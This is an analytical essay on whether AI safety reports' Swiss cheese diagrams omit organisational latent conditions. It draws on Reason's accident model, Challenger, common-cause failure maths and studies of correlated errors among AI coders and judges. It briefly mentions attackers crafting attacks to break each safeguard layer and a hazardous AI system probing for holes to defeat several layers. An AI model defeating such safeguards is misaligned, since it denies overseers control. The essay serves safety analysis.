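# Organisational causes in analyses of AI catastrophe: does the Swiss cheese model keep its latent conditions?

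## What did the original accident model say about organisations?

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems with several safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, each weakness in it is a hole, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up and let a hazard through. James Reason, an English psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model between the late 1980s and 2000, largely from investigations of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Pilots, doctors and oil companies adopted it.

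People who write about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), such as the risk of mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, now use the same picture. Their slices are layers of safeguards: training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it in use, and reviewing it before release. Engineers call this approach, in which one layer can hold when another fails, defence in depth. Reason took defence in depth for granted. He mostly tried to explain where the holes come from, and his explanation was largely about organisations.

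### Active failures and latent conditions

Most readers know the model from Reason (2000), *Human error*, a three-page article in the British Medical Journal. Reason wrote that holes have two sources. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a broken rule. Its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness created by the earlier decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers or top managers. It may lie unnoticed for years until it combines with an active failure and some local circumstance. Reason held that nearly all adverse events involve both.

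A latent condition can cause harm in two ways. It can make errors more likely in the workplace through understaffing, time pressure, fatigue, inexperience or bad equipment. It can also directly create a lasting hole in a defence, such as a design fault, an alarm that staff no longer trust or a written procedure that nobody can follow.

Two 1980s disasters discussed in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) illustrate the difference. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. This was an active failure by a crew that was overworked and undermanned, and managers were pressing hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. Chernobyl also involved the second route. The plan for the test that led to the explosion required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, which removed one defence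 before anyone in the control room had made a mistake. Better crew training can help with the first route but does very little about the second.

In 1990 Reason wrote of latent "failures". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model based partly on interviews, reports that he later replaced the word with "conditions" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a decision can leave a weakness behind without being an error. For example, a board can approve a sensible budget and still create a latent condition, and an investigator who looks only for managers' blunders will miss it.

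Wreathall also had a hand in the drawing. One evening in 1987, on a paper napkin in a pub, he sketched a row of overlapping planes and Reason put in the holes. The version that Reason published in 1990 has five planes:

1. the decision makers, meaning the system's architects and senior executives, who set goals and divide up money, equipment, people and time;
2. line management, which carries out the strategy in departments such as training, maintenance and operations;
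3. preconditions, such as reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce;
4. productive activities, the work itself;
5. defences.

Only the fifth plane consists of safeguards in the ordinary sense, so a version of the model that shows only a stack of safeguards leaves out the other four. Those four represent the organisation's everyday work, and the drawing was meant to trace a fallible decision from the top of the firm down to the place where it weakens something.

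Reason added that the higher a person's position, the more opportunity they have to create latent failures. In 1990 he listed regulators among the people likely to create them, along with designers, managers and maintenance staff, but he left regulators out of a shorter list in 2000.

Reason supported his emphasis on latent failures with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. It had analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of these, design faults 33% and manufacturing faults 7%, so at least 92% were man-made. Deficient procedures and documents accounted for 43% of the human performance problems. Failure to follow procedures accounted for only 16%, or about 8% of all root causes, and Reason took this 8% as roughly the operators' share.

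The figures are suggestive but weak evidence, because they come from one industry over two years, and some of the cases filed under lack of knowledge or miscommunication presumably involved operators too. Counts like this are also biased, since deeper investigations find more latent conditions. Reason conceded in 1990 that his idea would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident, and he wanted general indicators, like a blood pressure reading, that would show an organisation's condition beforehand. His practical case depended on finding latent conditions early. Nobody can foresee the particular slip that will set off an accident, but someone with access to the system and knowledge of it can look for understaffing or a bad procedure today. In 2000 he compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

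Reason argued in 1990 that organisations let latent conditions build up because production and safety draw on the same resources, and production tends to win in the short term. Money spent on production has fairly certain results and brings quick, clear feedback, whereas money spent on safety has uncertain results, and the feedback is intermittent, often misleading, and perhaps compelling only after a major accident. The result is production pressure, a push inside the organisation to deliver on schedule, which can arise without anyone meaning harm. Even when bad news reaches managers, they may blame careless operators. Reason observed that they often reinforce this belief by listing the safety devices and safe practices already in place, so even an accurate list of safeguards can help a manager avoid finding out what is wrong.

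### Culture as a common cause

If a system has many different defences, holes in all of them should very rarely line up. Yet well-defended systems do have disasters. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, offered an explanation, and it bears directly on any stack of safeguards. The argument goes as follows:

1. Complex hazardous systems have "hard" defences, such as automatic shutdowns and physical barriers, and "soft" ones, such as rules, training and alert staff. Because these are numerous and unlike one another, a single failure seldom gets past them all.
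2. For the same reason they lie scattered throughout the organisation.
3. They are therefore "only collectively vulnerable to something that is equally widespread".
4. The influence of culture extends to every part of an organisation, so culture is the most likely candidate.

Step 3 describes what reliability engineers call a common cause, a single condition that raises the failure probability of several layers at once. Safety culture, in step 4, means the shared attitudes and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when no rule settles the matter.

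Reason named three ways a poor safety culture causes harm. It produces more active failures, partly because managers neglect the working conditions that cause mistakes and partly because staff learn that output matters more than the rules. It creates more of the lasting holes, such as when managers buy inadequate equipment or play down emergency training. It also leaves known holes open, which he thought was the most insidious effect. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, for example, its London management noticed that tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings were unaccounted for. The group treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, but there had always been something more pressing.

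His oddest example is the Royal Navy of the mid-nineteenth century. With no major war to fight, captains competed to have the shiniest ship, which was the main way to win promotion. Crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they shone but were no longer watertight, though nobody had decided to weaken the hull. At Chernobyl the same process took half an hour. The operators disabled one safety system after another so that they could complete the test. The systems were independent mechanisms, but the operators had the same motive for disabling each of them.

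Defence in depth can itself make such a culture more likely. A miner can see the danger and will usually be wary of it, however bad the management. The operators of a heavily protected plant work at a distance from the hazard and rarely see anything go wrong, so they can easily stop being afraid. The many layers also make the system opaque. No one person understands all of it, so latent conditions can build up.

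Step 3 seems sound and does not depend on any particular view of culture. Step 4 is weaker, especially since Reason went on to claim that in a well-defended system only cultural influences are widespread enough. One executive's budget cut or deadline can affect a dozen departments without anyone's attitudes changing first. Reason's list of "cultural drivers" in the same article includes time pressure and cost-cutting, which are at least as much about money as belief. It is safer to read him as saying that the common cause is organisational, with culture as one important form of it.

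The evidence for the size of the effect is thin. Reason chose his cases because they were disasters. The nearest thing to a comparison is in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (Reason, 1997). In 1995 a passenger's chance of being involved in a fatal accident was 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines and 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42, although airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards. Reason attributed most of the gap to safety culture. He may be right, but he also accepted that national and company resources play a part, and the raw figures cannot separate the two.

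The same chapter also breaks safety culture down into practices an outsider could look for. Reason thought managers could build such a culture through these practices, without first changing anyone's values. In such a culture, staff report their own errors and near misses. They trust that management will not punish an honest mistake, though it will punish recklessness. In an emergency, control passes to the experts on the spot, whatever their rank. The organisation makes major reforms when the reports show they are needed. British Airways set up a reporting scheme of this kind in 1990. By 1995, pilots and other flight crew were filing more than three times as many safety reports. The number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. There was no comparison airline, so other changes may explain part of the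 fall.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Challenger* locates the technical failure in a joint of the right-hand solid rocket booster. Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the boosters in cylindrical segments. Each joint between segments had two sealing rings, a primary and a secondary O-ring, to keep hot gas from escaping, but in this joint the gas got past both.

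That joint's history makes the accident a good test of the model. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had eroded O-rings, but NASA and Thiokol had kept flying. NASA was also trying to keep up a demanding launch schedule. In a teleconference with NASA the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers objected to launching because unusual cold was forecast for that night. Managers overrode the objection, and the launch went ahead.

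In Reason's terms the facts sort as follows.

| Fact | Class | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the booster joint | Latent condition | Opened a lasting hole directly |
| Decision to keep flying after O-ring erosion | Latent condition | Left a known hole open |
| Schedule pressure | Latent condition | Made a bad launch decision more likely |
| Unusual cold | Local trigger | Brought the weakness out on that day |
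| Decision to launch after the teleconference | Arguable | Removed the last check before launch |

In the Challenger accident, the decision to live with O-ring erosion belongs among the latent conditions, while the erosion itself was only a symptom. Reason classed the cold night as a local trigger in 1990, and in 1998 he listed Challenger among the accidents in which safeguards had worn away while nothing much seemed to happen.

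The launch decision is harder to classify. It took effect within a day, as an active failure would, but active failures are committed by people in direct contact with the system, and the people who overruled the engineers were managers in a meeting. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, who give Challenger as their example, reading accident reports convinced Reason that a catastrophe can happen with no active error. In a 1993 version of the model, he added a separate path from management decisions straight to the defences. Treating the launch decision as a latent condition fits his definitions better, and it means that Challenger resulted from latent conditions and a cold night.

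The third row of the table is seriously disputed. In the usual account, shared by the official inquiry and the press, NASA managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book of the same name, presents her ten years of work on the records as an attempt to refute this account of calculated wrongdoing. Vaughan describes a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept departures from what the design allows because those departures have not yet caused harm. The two accounts disagree about what the managers knew and intended, but both place the cause inside the organisation. Vaughan's is, if anything, closer to Reason's, since it doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly by the organisation's own standards.

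The joint also shows how a common cause can undermine a backup. The secondary O-ring was there in case the primary one failed, but both sat in the same joint through the same cold night. Similarly, the contractor's engineers, the contractor's managers and NASA's reviewers were three layers of human checks on paper, but all three were working to the same launch date.

### How the holes became random

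Reason's drawings lost their organisational content in stages, while his text kept it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the 1997 version as still showing unsafe acts and workplace factors at right angles to the accident's path, so that each weakness could have its own causes. The 1998 figure labelled some holes as due to active failures and others as due to latent conditions. The 2000 figure had two labels, "hazards" and "losses", and no causal pathways. Larouzee and Le Coze explain that Reason was simplifying for medical readers, who knew less about such work than people in aviation or nuclear power.

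Many popular accounts then attributed the holes to chance, describing them as random in place and size. Vliegramp Faro's *Swiss Cheese model* (2019), a page on a Dutch website about the crash of a Martinair airliner at Faro, reproduces a description from the aviation safety site SKYbrary in which the defences are "randomly-holed" slices. The same description mentions organisational influence as a level of failure, but this influence no longer explains where the holes are. Even Perneger, a careful reader of the model, wrote that the holes open and close at random and that harm follows when they happen to align.

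Reason gave some encouragement to this. He wrote that the holes continually open, shut and move, and that accidents are rare because the alignment is brief. But he regarded only the trigger and the individual slip as unpredictable. In 2000 he insisted that mishaps themselves were "far from being random" and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is there. His 1998 article gives an example from aviation. In about half of the accidents in which a crew flew an aircraft into the ground without realising where it was, the aircraft belonged to the less than 3% of the world fleet that had no ground proximity warning system. These aircraft therefore had roughly thirty times the rate of such accidents that other aircraft had. Operators without the warning system may also have been worse in other respects, but that would be further evidence that holes cluster because of decisions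 people have made.

Perneger tested how professionals interpreted the simplified picture. He showed the figure from 2000, with its labels hidden, to people at a healthcare quality conference and on the internet, and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model well or fairly well. Only 33% of them said that a hole could represent a latent error, and 20% that it could represent an unsafe act, whereas 64% chose the more general "weakness in defences". Asked how to make the system safer, 89% would plug a hole and 32% would add a slice. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, so the percentages are rough.

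Losing the latent conditions affects what people do about risk. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include a convention for marking sides on X-rays and scans, a rule that the surgeon signs the site on first meeting the patient, and a second check in the operating room. If each check sometimes fails for its own reasons, a fourth is worth adding, because an error then gets through only when all four fail together. But if the hospital is short of staff and behind on its operating list, people will rush all three checks on the same days, and the same tired people will rush the fourth. More staff would improve every check, but someone who thinks the holes are random has no reason to consider hiring them.

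Some safety scientists consider even Reason's full model too simple and too linear. For AI, however, the more pressing question is whether writers on catastrophe have used the full model or only its slices and holes, without the causes of the holes. The training, filters, monitors and reviews that protect the public from a dangerous AI system all have weaknesses, and the developer's managers decide how much time, money and staff each of them gets, under whatever pressure competitors and regulators apply.

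## How much does a stack of safeguards depend on its layers failing independently?

The failure probabilities of safeguard layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. Four independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together in one of every 10,000 dangerous events, on average, and each further layer of the same quality would cut the risk tenfold. This accounts for much of the appeal of defence in depth, since nobody has to build a single layer that works 9,999 times in 10,000.

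The general rule looks similar, except that each probability takes account of the failures before it:

P(all four fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given that 1, 2 and 3 failed)

The probability that all four layers fail is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about why layers fail. The product rule, which multiplies the layers' individual failure probabilities, is the special case in which earlier failures don't change the probability of later ones. That is a strong assumption. If a filter misses a dangerous request, the request may be unusually clever, the filter and the monitor behind it may have learned from the same data, or the company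 may have cut the testing budget for both. Each of these possibilities should raise one's estimate of the probability that the monitor will miss the request too.

### A latent condition in numbers

A very simple model is enough to show what a latent condition does to the product. Suppose that with probability q an organisation is in a bad state: it is short of staff, say, or rushing to meet a deadline. In that state each layer fails with probability b. The rest of the time each layer fails with a smaller probability g. Within either state the layers fail independently. The probability that all n layers fail together is then

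(1 − q)gⁿ + qbⁿ

Suppose an organisation spends 10% of its time in a bad state (q = 0.1), when each layer fails with probability b = 0.5, and the rest in a good state, when each layer fails with probability g = 0.0556. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, because 0.9 × 0.0556 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so its long-run failure rate is the same as in the independent case. For four layers, the good state contributes about 0.00001 to the joint risk and the bad state contributes 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 0.00625. The total is about 0.0063, some 63 times the 0.0001 expected under independence, and almost all of it comes from the bad state.

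The general rule gives the same total. The first layer fails 10% of the time. Half of those failures happen in the bad state, so a first failure raises the chance that the organisation is in the bad state from 10% to 50%, and the chance that the second layer fails from 10% to 28%. After two failures, the bad state is 90% likely and the third layer fails 46% of the time. If the third layer fails too, the fourth fails 49% of the time. Multiplying the four failure probabilities gives 0.0063.

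These inputs are illustrative and not measured from any organisation. The result is also very sensitive to b, the layers' failure rate in the bad state. If b is only 20%, and g rises to keep the overall rate at 10%, the joint risk is about 0.0002, roughly twice the independent figure. If b is 90%, the joint risk is about 0.066, more than 650 times the independent figure.

The direction of the error depends much less on the inputs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyse a committee of AI models that accepts a proposal only if every member approves. Like a stack of safeguards, it lets a bad proposal through only when all n members err. They show that if the members' judgments share a common factor, the probability that all of them err is always greater than pⁿ, where p is the average error rate. This follows from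 Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the nth powers of a set of error rates is at least the nth power of their average. In the example above, the bad days add far more to the joint risk than the good days take away.

This result assumes that the shared factor affects every layer in the same direction. A condition that weakened one layer and strengthened another could bring the joint risk below the product of the layers' individual risks. For instance, a company that distrusts its filter might put more people on monitoring. Haste and staff shortages, however, seem unlikely to strengthen any layer.

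For two layers, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the exact probability that both fail as the product of their average failure rates plus a correction, their covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. In the worked example, the product is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.0178, so both layers fail together 2.8% of the time.

Ghanem discusses software that one AI model writes and another checks. Under a widely used engineering standard, the checker should be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that the developer and checker can be two companies that meet all three conditions but license the same AI model and share its blind spots. An AI company's stack of safeguards has the opposite problem, since its layers may be quite different technically but one management pays for all of them. In both cases,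 one kind of separation is poor evidence that failures are statistically independent.

The two-state model also changes which improvements are worth making. The table starts from the four-layer example and alters one thing at a time.

| Change | Probability that all layers fail | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0063 | – |
| Add a fifth layer that shares the bad state | 0.0031 | 2 times |
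| Halve q, the time spent in the bad state | 0.0031 | 2 times |
| Add a fifth layer that fails 10% of the time in either state | 0.0006 | 10 times |
| Halve b, the failure rate of each layer in the bad state | 0.0004 | 16 times |

A fifth layer of the same kind only halves the risk, because in the bad state it fails half the time, like the others. It would take ten such layers to reach the 0.0001 that the product rule gives for four. Halving the time the organisation spends in the bad state reduces the risk as much as adding the fifth layer.

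The last two rows complicate the claim that organisations matter more than technology. A fifth layer unaffected by the organisation's troubles is five times as useful as one that shares them, though both fail one time in ten on average. Halving b helps even more, and much of that work could be technical, such as adding an automatic shutdown that doesn't need anyone to be watching. It means improving all four layers, so it may also cost the most, but the model does not include costs. The model also assumes that the hazard does not search for holes in the layers. An AI system that did could defeat several layers at once, even in a well-run company.

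### The engineers' shortcut

Nuclear engineers have allowed for shared causes in their risk calculations since at least 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. In its handbook on risk assessment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, splits a component's total failure probability Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures of that component alone. The second covers failures from a shared cause, which in this model disables every component in the group at once. Suppose Q is 0.1 for each of four layers and β is also 0.1. Each layer then fails alone with probability 0.09, and the shared cause occurs with probability 0.01. The probability that all four fail is about 0.09⁴ + 0.01, or 0.0101, which is about a hundred times what it would be if the layers failed independently. A fifth layer lowers this only to 0.0100, because it does not reduce the 0.01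 contributed by the shared cause. A β of about 0.06 would reproduce the 0.0063 of the two-state model.

The assumption that everything in the group fails together is harsh. The NRC notes that nuclear plants have mostly moved to finer models, which also allow for causes that disable two components out of three. Engineers estimate their parameters from records of real failures. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful where such records are scarce or a simpler approach is enough. Safeguards against AI catastrophe seem a clear case of scarce records, since there are no long records of whole stacks failing.

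Organisational causes enter the calculation through its shared part. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that risk models include common-cause failure because factors such as a poor maintenance process can defeat redundancy, and the models do not represent those factors explicitly. Apart from the analysis of human error, this is the main way nuclear risk models reflect the organisation. The models therefore account for Reason's latent conditions, but mostly within a single parameter that also covers shared designs and shared environments. *Incorporating organizational factors into probabilistic safety assessment of nuclear power plants* (Galán, Mosleh and Izquierdo, 2007) describes a more explicit method, which links organisational variables in a network of conditional probabilities.

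Even nuclear practice covers fewer shared causes of failure than Reason's argument about culture would require. The NRC usually groups only components with the same job in the same system, such as a plant's emergency diesel generators. Analysts have too little data to estimate shared causes across different systems, although such causes exist. In 1998, electric and steam-powered pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee failed because of the same sort of packing. A filter, a human monitor and a review board have much less in common than those pumps, so a method that grouped only similar components would treat them as independent.

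### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The classic test of independence comes from N-version programming, a software method in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The case for the method's reliability assumes that versions written separately will fail independently.

The computer scientists Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the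 27 resulting versions on a million further cases each and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough for 99% confidence.

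Shared teaching does not seem to explain the result, because every common fault examined involved programs from both universities. The mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so even people who have never met can make the same mistakes.

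Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising from their experiment, because they had tested one fairly small program and most of their programmers had little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

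An experiment can refute independence much more easily than it can confirm it. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two layers each fail once in 100,000 trials, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion, and checking that rate would take many times ten billion trials. Anyone who multiplies the layers' failure rates to estimate the risk of a very rare catastrophe is therefore relying on an argument that the layers are independent, because no test could produce enough data to confirm it.

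### Shared errors among AI models

AI models now write software, check other models' work and monitor their behaviour, so several layers of a stack may be AI models. If those models make the same mistakes, they provide less protection than the same number of independent layers would.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They had 23 models each attempt the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed a screen of 200 test cases. In a million further tests, two or more of these 48 programs failed together 429 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they tested the circle that passes through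 all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which any two sound ones would outvote. The worst trios still failed 419 times, almost as many as the 429 failures at the 95th percentile for single programs, because voting removed the errors peculiar to one program but not the shared ones.

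In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) give the clearest estimate of how much shared errors reduce the benefit of redundancy. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and counted a solution as reliable only if it passed every test. Single solutions were reliable 88% of the time on average, and majority votes among five were reliable 91% of the time. That gain is 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When all five solutions came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones, which is discouraging for safeguards that have to work in unusual conditions.

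Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time, and those they used are well behind the best of late 2026. It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more, even if different companies had made them. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that the failures of the strongest models overlapped least with those of other models.

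The two studies measured different things, which may account for some of the conflict. Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer the models chose when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at how often both were wrong on the same test. The second measure is closer to what matters in a stack, because a hazard gets through if every layer fails, even if they fail in different ways.

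Several researchers have studied AI models as judges, a job more like that of a safeguard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked how one sentence bears on another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Kohli converted the overlap in their errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

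Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and five are equivalent to 1.96. No number of judges with this correlation could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Some of their answers on those items may be defensible, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. However, adjusting for that disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy of 72% and the roughly 94% that independent judges would have reached.

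Li and Hai, whose committee model appears above, also collected 174,384 votes from 28 AI models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They treat each judge's score as a common factor plus private noise, so adding judges averages out the noise but not the common factor. They estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the underlying scores of openly available models from different families, and close to 1 between repeated answers from the same model. At a correlation of 0.6, their formula implies that a majority vote among infinitely many judges, each wrong 20% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

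Most of these results concern majority votes, but in a stack, one layer that blocks can be enough to stop the hazard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a lone correct answer, whereas a stack in which any layer can block would act on it. Such a stack also blocks whenever any layer raises a false alarm, so a company under pressure to keep its product usable has a reason to weaken the layers that block most often. The percentages above therefore do not translate directly into failure rates for a stack, but they do show that errors overlap heavily even among models from different companies. A stack built from such models will have a joint failure rate higher than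 the product of its layers' individual failure rates.

### What tests of the layers leave out

All these experiments vary the programmer, the model or the programming language, and hold the organisation fixed. Knight and Leveson gave every student the same kind of acceptance test, and the AI researchers ran every model under conditions they chose. None of the experiments tested what happens when a manager brings the deadline forward halfway through or halves the number of people who check the results. They can therefore reveal design weaknesses that the layers share, but not a common cause of failure in the organisation that runs the layers.

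The two-state model illustrates how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a company tests its four layers in a month when it is fully staffed and in no hurry. It will find that each layer fails 5.6% of the time and that the failures are uncorrelated, because the layers fail independently within each state. Multiplying the four rates gives a joint risk of about 1 in 105,000, but the long-run risk is about 1 in 160, more than 600 times as high. Running more tests in the same month would make the company more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

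Nuclear regulators and plant operators have disagreed for years about when a component's failure can be treated as isolated. Operators often conclude that it was isolated because the backup passed a test or contains different parts. The NRC's 2018 report explains why the agency rejects this reasoning, using the example of two motor-operated valves at a plant with badly controlled procedures. The first valve fails because staff set a switch wrongly. The switch on the second valve may be set correctly, but the same poor procedures could have led staff to install its packing badly. Inspectors therefore record the fault as inadequate control of procedures, and the NRC raises its estimate of the probability that both valves will fail, even if the second has passed a test.

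Plant analysts have repeatedly disputed this treatment, and the NRC concedes that its methods sometimes overestimate the risk and sometimes underestimate it. The reasoning is still sound, and it is the same inference as in the worked example, where a single failure raised the chance of a bad state from 10% to 50%. To measure q and b directly, a researcher would need to follow many organisations, or one organisation through good and bad periods, and record how each layer performed. A test campaign at one company in one month provides only one observation of the organisation, even if it includes many millions of cases.

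## Which AI safety reports and plans count only technical layers?

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses competition, incentives and company culture, but separately from its Swiss cheese diagram of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether AI safety techniques are likely to fail together. It deliberately leaves organisations out of the analysis, yet the first cause of failure it lists is unwillingness to pay for safety. Both texts therefore contain latent conditions in Reason's sense, but they mostly leave readers to connect these conditions with the layers.

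### The slices in the international reports

Governments set up the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and over 100 experts contribute. They review the evidence but make no policy recommendations.

A Swiss cheese diagram appeared in an update between the first and second reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, draw four slices:

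1. training interventions, such as having people rate a model's answers and training it towards the ones they prefer;
2. deployment interventions, such as filters that make it harder to get harmful outputs;
3. post-deployment monitoring, such as watermarks that help investigators trace AI-generated content;
4. societal resilience, meaning society's ability to resist harm, recover from it or adapt to it.

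The first three layers are technical, and the update mentions the fourth, societal resilience, only for completeness. All four would fit on the defences plane, the last of five in Reason's 1990 drawing. The update has no counterpart to his planes for decision makers, line management, working conditions and everyday work. The update's drawing labels a hole as a vulnerability in a defence layer but doesn't show where the hole came from.

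According to the caption, all current techniques have flaws, but layering them can offer much stronger protection. The amount of protection depends on how independently the layers fail, which Bengio and colleagues do not discuss. They do warn that sophisticated attackers can get past several layers by designing an attack to break each one.

Most of the organisational material is in a separate part of the update, on institutions, which describes how governments and companies are turning technical methods into rules and procedures, many of them voluntary. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of companies' earlier voluntary commitments. It found that companies had done best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy. Watermarking belongs to the third slice, so this is evidence that a company's choices affect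 the size of the holes. It also suggests that weak commitment need not damage every safeguard equally, which is a reason for caution about treating the organisation as a single common cause.

Two remarks in the technical part come closer to Reason's latent conditions. One is that rapid development and deployment make it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect data on how well they work. The other is that limiting a model's dangerous capabilities can conflict with commercial goals, because the coding skill that customers pay for is also useful for cyberattacks. Although the update does not say so, the rapid pace is a latent condition that could affect every slice, because it leaves the developer unaware of the holes in all of them.

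### Organisational layers and organisational causes

The 2026 report has a Swiss cheese diagram with nearly the same caption, but it defines defence in depth more broadly, as a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures. Its list of ways to reduce risk includes vetting users, publishing rules on acceptable use and releasing a model in stages. So, strictly speaking, the 2026 report does not count only technical layers.

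Adding organisational measures as layers is different from explaining the holes in the layers by organisational causes. A review panel that can stop a release is a safeguard layer, while a deadline that makes the panel rush is a latent condition. The same deadline may also rush the testers and the people who build the filters, and a developer could add more panels without changing it.

Independence is more prominent than it was in the update. Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards", and a table in the same section uses similar words. They treat independence as part of the definition of defence in depth, or perhaps as a design goal, and neither passage explains how to check for it. They may mean only that each safeguard can work without the others, which is a weaker property than statistical independence. Each of Knight and Leveson's 27 student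 programs could work without the others, but they still failed together far more often than chance would predict.

Their example comes from public health. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing together can reduce infections substantially, although none works perfectly alone. The three measures work in different ways, so many of their failures will be separate. But all three depend partly on people's willingness to follow health advice. Someone who distrusts the authorities may skip the vaccine and the mask and be careless about washing, so distrust is a plausible common cause of failure in all three.

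### Where the report discusses competition

Bengio and colleagues discuss organisational causes at length in the 2026 report. In a section on the challenges of managing AI risk, they explain that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals, for example by losing market share when they delay a release for more testing. Countries may face a similar choice if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Elsewhere, they note that culture, leadership and incentives affect how risk management works in practice.

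Bengio and colleagues come closest to Reason's argument in the section on loss of control over AI systems, where they write that organisations deploying AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Their examples are limiting what a system is permitted to do, limiting the resources it can reach, and using it only where failures would matter less. One pressure could therefore be a common cause of weakness in several safeguards. The passage refers readers to the discussion of competition but does not mention the stack of layers, and competition is also missing from the passage that explains the stack.

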